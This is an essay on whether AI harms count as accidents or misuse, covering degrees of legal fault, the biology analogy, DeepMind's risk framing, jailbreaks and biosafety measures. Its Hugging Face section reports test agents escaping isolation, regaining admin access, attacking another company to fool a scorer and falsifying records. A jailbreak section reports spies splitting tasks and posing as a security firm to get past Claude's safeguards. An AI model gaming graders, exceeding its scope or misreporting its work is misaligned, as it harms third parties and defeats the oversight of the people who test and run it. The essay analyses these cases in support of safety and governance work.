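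In May 2023 a forum post, *Proposal*, recommended calling the risk from misaligned AI an accident risk, as in an industrial accident with heavy machinery. People who know about car crashes and factory injuries would immediately understand that the harm need not be intended. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because society doesn't let a factory rely on its owner's good intentions or on one expert's brilliant safety plan. The post therefore used "accident" to ask for more responsibility, whereas Krueger feared the word would mean less. One commenter objected to the word because a struggle against a powerful AI that chose to destroy humanity would sound more like a war.

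Krueger and Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse do not make a good dichotomy for existential risk. Byrnes's reason was a hypothetical case in which two countries' AGIs wipe out humanity while trying to win a war for them, though neither system has malfunctioned and neither country is necessarily a "bad actor". Byrnes still considered such cases marginal, while Krueger thought the split was hardly ever useful.

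### Degrees of fault

A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested using criminal law's finer scale for AI. The scale runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, defines the four levels of fault similarly, as acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The examples below imagine a company whose AI agent wrecks another firm's database.

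| Level | State of mind | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Wants the harm | The company orders the agent to wreck the database |
| Known side effect | Doesn't want the harm, but is practically certain of it | The company orders the agent to copy the data, knowing that this will almost certainly wreck the database |
| Recklessness | Knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and takes it anyway | Staff see the agent wreck databases in tests, then release it unchanged |
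| Negligence | Should know of such a risk | Staff skip tests that any competent developer would run |
| Accident | Could not reasonably know | The agent has a flaw that no competent developer would have found |

Byrnes would use "accident" for recklessness and negligence too, while Krueger wants to keep them apart from it.

Courts distinguish between intending a harm and knowingly risking it. In the House of Lords case *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a man had killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because, for a finding of intent, English law required him to have foreseen serious injury as virtually certain. By analogy, a developer who sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster and carries on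 may be reckless, but does not intend the disaster.

The scale can also describe several people involved in the same harm. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages intends to steal, while the chatbot's developer may have been negligent about safeguards. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) says that a company could be reckless if it deploys a high-stakes system with no procedure for validating it, and could be negligent if it fails to test a medical AI on groups missing from the training data.

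Recent lawsuits are largely about such degrees of fault. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 because the company's AI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing that July. The state does not need to show that OpenAI wanted this. It accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but an industry-wide problem is also easier to foresee.

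The word "misuse" can also shift responsibility to the user, even when the user is the person harmed. After Adam Raine's suicide, his family sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time* that the family changed their claim in October 2025 from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, alleging that OpenAI had relaxed relevant safeguards. OpenAI's legal response, quoted in Futurism, attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of the product.

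But fault is often hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that developers can argue they could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. They might also argue that a user's jailbreak broke the chain of causation, though the paper would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests comparing what companies do with published risk-management standards as one way to establish negligence.

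A finer scale doesn't solve the problem of looking only at the last step either. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it hadn't put a second employee in the car, but prosecutors had declined to charge the company.

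The scale seems more useful for judging people after harm occurs than for planning safeguards. An engineer can fix a faulty brake without knowing whether a court would call its designer reckless or negligent.

### Whether biology is a good model

David Manheim rejects the comparison with biology more broadly in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. He first argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly, have evolved defences and are heavily researched. AI could cause harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and political institutions, few of which were designed to withstand it. A commenter objected that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, but Manheim replied that these are similarly static and increasingly well understood.

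Remedies for biological risks are also better developed than those for AI risk. Laboratories have spent decades reducing accidents, health systems can redirect resources to a pandemic, and a treaty bans biological weapons. Manheim considered most AI remedies theoretical and estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on them.

Manheim's last contrast was about standards. Biologists have rules for handling pathogens, and doctors know which diseases to report and to whom. At the time he wrote, AI companies had no clear duty to report incidents and no official body to report them to.

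New laws have made much of that last contrast out of date. The European Union now requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to do adversarial testing and report incidents, as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) explains. The same paper describes a Chinese framework that sorts AI risks into five tiers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that these two laws cover intentional misuse only partially, while the EU's code of practice covers it fully. All these rules are much newer than those for laboratories, and AI still has no equivalent of the Biological Weapons Convention.

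Byrnes objected to how Manheim framed the question. He argued that nobody can add up the similarities between two things, subtract the differences and decide whether they are analogous overall. For example, he and Manheim are very alike when the topic is anatomy and probably quite different when it is films, so asking whether they are alike in general is meaningless. In his view, a difference between biology and AI matters only if it undermines the particular point that someone is using the analogy to make.

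Manheim answered that people were in fact using the analogy carelessly. He had no objection to saying that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control, but he objected to the general claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. He offered to add "often" to "unhelpful" in his title, which Byrnes considered an improvement.

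Byrnes's test seems right, and most of Manheim's contrasts do little to weaken the accident–misuse split. AI may have far more targets than a virus, but a developer still needs different safeguards against a malicious customer and a malfunctioning model. Manheim's observation about incentives does matter for accidents, however. Laboratory researchers tend to accept safety rules partly because the rules protect them from infection. An AI developer who skips a safety test is usually in no more danger than anyone else, so regulators may have to give developers a reason to follow safety rules.

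## Where the line between accident and misuse blurs in AI

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools. Unlike a pathogen, which may evolve but cannot study its containment, an agent can look for a way around whatever stops it. So when an agent does something harmful that its developer never wanted, it's hard to say whether the harm was an accident or an attack by the agent.

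### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

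OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a code as proof. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible, and agents stuck with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but one found that it could leave messages in a storage system they all used. About 1,200 agents ended up in contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

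Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof codes without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and some looked for clues in data held at Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the aim as stealing solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer.

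There is a good case for calling this an accident. Nobody wanted it to happen, and ordinary engineering faults contributed, including the impossible tasks and the flawed isolation. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, wrote that the models had been told by OpenAI to hack but "not told to leave the building". The agents were also cheating at an assigned task, much like Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot that disabled its own vision.

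But the agents also behaved like attackers. They divided the work, and some recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. They wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assignment. Even so, more than 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. They gave practical reasons, and they also tended to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of what an agent had done in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, though all the falsifications they found were small tests.

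At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong forum user asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

If these agents were attackers, they were unusual. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as Greenblatt (2026) wrote, because they were mostly concerned with the automatic scorer. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some of those still running blamed an expired password or server maintenance and decided to wait, whereas a spy would probably have realised what had happened.

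The findings about motive are provisional. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

There is stronger evidence that the agents could get around defences. In late June, an agent gained administrator access to the shared storage system. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, fixed the weakness that had allowed the administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which also erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted testing on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents were leaving messages again, which they could do without special access.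 Within days, agents had regained administrator access.

This history partly supports California's claim, in its November lawsuit, that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI knew before it restarted the tests that agents had gained access they should not have had, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company was much harder to foresee. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), so the state evidently doesn't regard it as an isolated event. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

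Proposals for learning from the incident also combine the two ways of seeing it. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, much as airlines do with accidents. It also wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them, The Decoder reported. Investigations of engine failures do not normally need to consider motive.

### Who the adversary is

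Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake has no adversary, because neither the user nor the system knew the harm would follow. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody had told it the line needed maintenance.

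The break-in was misalignment by this definition, since the agents recognised that they were going beyond their assignment. Lin and colleagues, who divide safety from security by intent, class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved. DeepMind's researchers agree that misalignment does not require a malicious person, but they borrow heavily from security when choosing defences.

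Two lines of defence have been proposed. The first is to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. The second is to assume that the training has failed and treat the model as an "untrusted insider", limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Laboratories have the same problem with insiders, as the anthrax letters suggested, but an AI company has some advantages: it can record everything an agent does, read much of its written reasoning and test thousands of copies. But the records are useful only if the agent can't alter them, so the falsified transcripts are worrying even though they came from small tests.

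DeepMind's paper spends little time on mistakes, partly because defences built to withstand an adversary should also stop unintentional errors. This seems right where such defences exist. A bank that requires a second person to approve large transfers can catch an AI agent's error as well as an attempted theft. But many settings lack these defences because nobody there has reason to expect an attacker. The paper relies on ordinary safety engineering in those settings, except for military systems and research that might produce a dangerous technology before anyone recognises the danger.

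The weak point of the classification is the word "knowingly". The paper counts an AI system as knowing something if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if the system could never state that reason. By this definition, a model that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity is misaligned, whereas a model that tells a joke to someone at a funeral, with no way of knowing about the funeral, has made a mistake. This distinction helps developers decide whether to look for the fault inside the model or in its surroundings. But "adversary" is a poor description of the loan model, because it doesn't try to evade anyone. Better training data and ordinary testing would probably do more to fix it than treating it as an adversary.

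DeepMind's researchers write that their risk areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. In that case, the researchers would use defences against both misuse and misalignment.

### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user may well intend harm, but the model also does something its developer trained it to refuse. Qi and colleagues describe this as a security failure (an attacker defeats the model's safeguard) that can lead to a safety failure (the model's answer hurts somebody).

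People can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is depending on which end of the chain they look at. Critics of jailbreak research have pointed out that when someone tricks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions are often too naive to be useful. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is a critical part of the system, so breaking it is a security failure whether or not the answer is useful. The critics' point was reasonable as a description of the harm that the models of 2024 could do. But more capable models give better answers, and a developer that waits for a harmful answer before repairing the safeguard will repair it too late.

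Testing a safeguard against the wrong people also makes it easy to misjudge. Developers train models to refuse by collecting many examples of forbidden requests, which works fairly well when people ask plainly. But Qi and colleagues found that early adversarial tests of language models seldom included the methods that security researchers use. They also warn against dismissing refusal training as worthless because jailbreaks defeat it, since it still prevents a good deal of harm that nobody intended.

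Not everyone who attacks a safeguard means harm. Qi and colleagues mention people who provoke a model out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016. To the developer, this behaviour looks much like a criminal's, at least at first.

Anthropic described a much more serious case in November 2025. Two months earlier it had detected a spying campaign and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. To get past Claude's safeguards, the spies split the attack into small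 tasks that looked innocent and claimed to work for a security firm running defensive tests.

The spies' use of Claude was plainly misuse. Claude was not pursuing an aim of its own, and the spies would have been to blame even if the safeguards had been terrible. But Anthropic could not change the spies' intentions, so it had to improve what it could control, such as its detection of attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests.

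The campaign also suffered from an ordinary malfunction. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic's honest customers would like this fault fixed, but fixing it would also help future spies.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make a broader version of this argument about future AI with general abilities. A system that reliably does what people want may also do so for malicious people. They argue that many current methods for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They don't think this is inevitable and recommend combining alignment with safeguards that are hard to defeat, methods for controlling AI systems, and, especially, good governance.

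The source of an attack may make little difference to the victim at first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July break-in on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests, according to KQED. The company had to block the intrusion whether it came from spies or from an experiment that had gone out of control. Motive became more important afterwards, when people wanted to know whom to blame and how to prevent another attack.

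### Shared measures and separate ones

Accidents and misuse overlap enough that one set of measures might seem sensible for both, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* considers how far this can go in biology. It argues that people concerned about AI and dangerous biological materials have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI is likely to speed up biological work and bring more people into it, so the total number of accidents may rise even if the average experiment becomes no riskier. Accidents also happen in secret weapons programmes, as one did at Sverdlovsk.

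Many of the measures GovAI discusses reduce both accident and misuse risk, like those WHO places in the overlap between biosafety and biosecurity. Restricting access to dangerous materials keeps out both untrained people and thieves, and near-miss reports can reveal that someone is working outside the required procedures.

These shared measures are especially useful for what GovAI calls grey-zone actors, such as hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous material at the margins of the normal rules. Their intentions are good or unclear. A hobbyist who skips a containment procedure to save money deliberately breaks a rule without meaning to hurt anyone. Screening for malicious people would miss them, and so would safety training only for staff at established laboratories.

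GovAI has four priorities:

- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities, or to other controlled tools that pose biological risks, would need a biosafety certificate or similar assurance.
- A central registry would collect incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, building on existing reporting systems.
- Insurers, grant-makers and investors would take biosafety standards into account before providing cover or money.
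- Automated "self-driving" laboratories would have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

The certificate is the clearest example of a measure that serves both purposes. It would encourage hobbyists to get training and hinder untrained people with bad intentions. But a qualified scientist who wanted to start an epidemic could get one too. GovAI acknowledges this kind of limit. It regards biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence, but "not a substitute for targeted biosecurity measures" against the most catastrophic risks.

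AI companies can similarly use some of the same measures against both accidents and misuse. DeepMind's plans against misuse and misalignment both rely on monitoring and restricted access. To guard against misuse, the company restricts who can use a dangerous model, and to guard against misalignment, it restricts what the model itself can access.

A measure that works well against accidents can also fail completely against an opponent. Lin and colleagues give an example from computer networks. When Alice sends Bob a message, she can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob's calculation will almost certainly give a different number, and he'll know something went wrong. But an eavesdropper who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect that, Alice and Bob need a calculation that depends on a secret key.

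Watermarks in AI-generated text have the same weakness. They help people recognise the text when an honest user leaves them in place, but someone who knows enough about the system can remove them by rewriting the text. Qi and colleagues worry that lawmakers will adopt such measures for honest users and expect them to work against dishonest ones too.

Some evidence suggests that security gets neglected when people assume that safety covers it. American regulators already had risk-management rules for medical devices, but in 2014 they had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider hacking. Qi and colleagues found that Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and that none of those five uses referred to the security of AI. A word count is a crude measure, but the device rules suggest that someone has to raise the question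 of attackers explicitly.

### Four cases compared

Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a person meant the harm, which affects blame, punishment and deterrence. The second is whether the defence faces a threat that adapts to it, which affects how strong the defence has to be and how to test it. The two questions usually have the same answer in a laboratory, where a thief acts on a plan and a leaking virus does not, but their answers differ more often in AI.

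| Case | Did a person mean the harm? | Does the defence face something that adapts to it? | Defences that follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain malfunction, such as an AI system that overloads a power line | No | No | Testing in varied conditions, automatic checks on risky actions, gradual release |
| A jailbreak by a malicious user | Yes | Yes, the user tries new approaches | Expert attacks on the safeguards before release, monitoring, limits on access |
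| The agents' break-in at Hugging Face | No | Yes, the agents look for other routes | Better training and better-designed tests, strict isolation, records the agents cannot alter, outside monitoring |
| An honest but unskilled user who does hazardous work with AI help | No | Usually not | Training, certification, supervision, physical containment |

The break-in resembles the malfunction because no human intended it, and it resembles the jailbreak because the agents can adapt to defenses. An AI company that considered only human intent might give the problem to the people who handle ordinary faults. They would rightly remove the impossible tasks, but they might not expect the next group of agents to search for weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. If the company considered only adaptation, it might leave everything to its security staff, who could build stronger barriers without asking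 why training had produced agents so ready to cross them. A company can retrain its agents, though it can't deter them with the threat of prison, as a government can deter some criminals.

Whether an unskilled user's case counts as accident or misuse can change during a conversation. If a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, an impatient hobbyist may reword the question until it answers, jailbreaking the model without wishing anyone harm. The developer can't easily tell this person from a would-be poisoner from the messages alone. A certificate of the kind GovAI proposes would at least give the developer something to check besides the user's motives.
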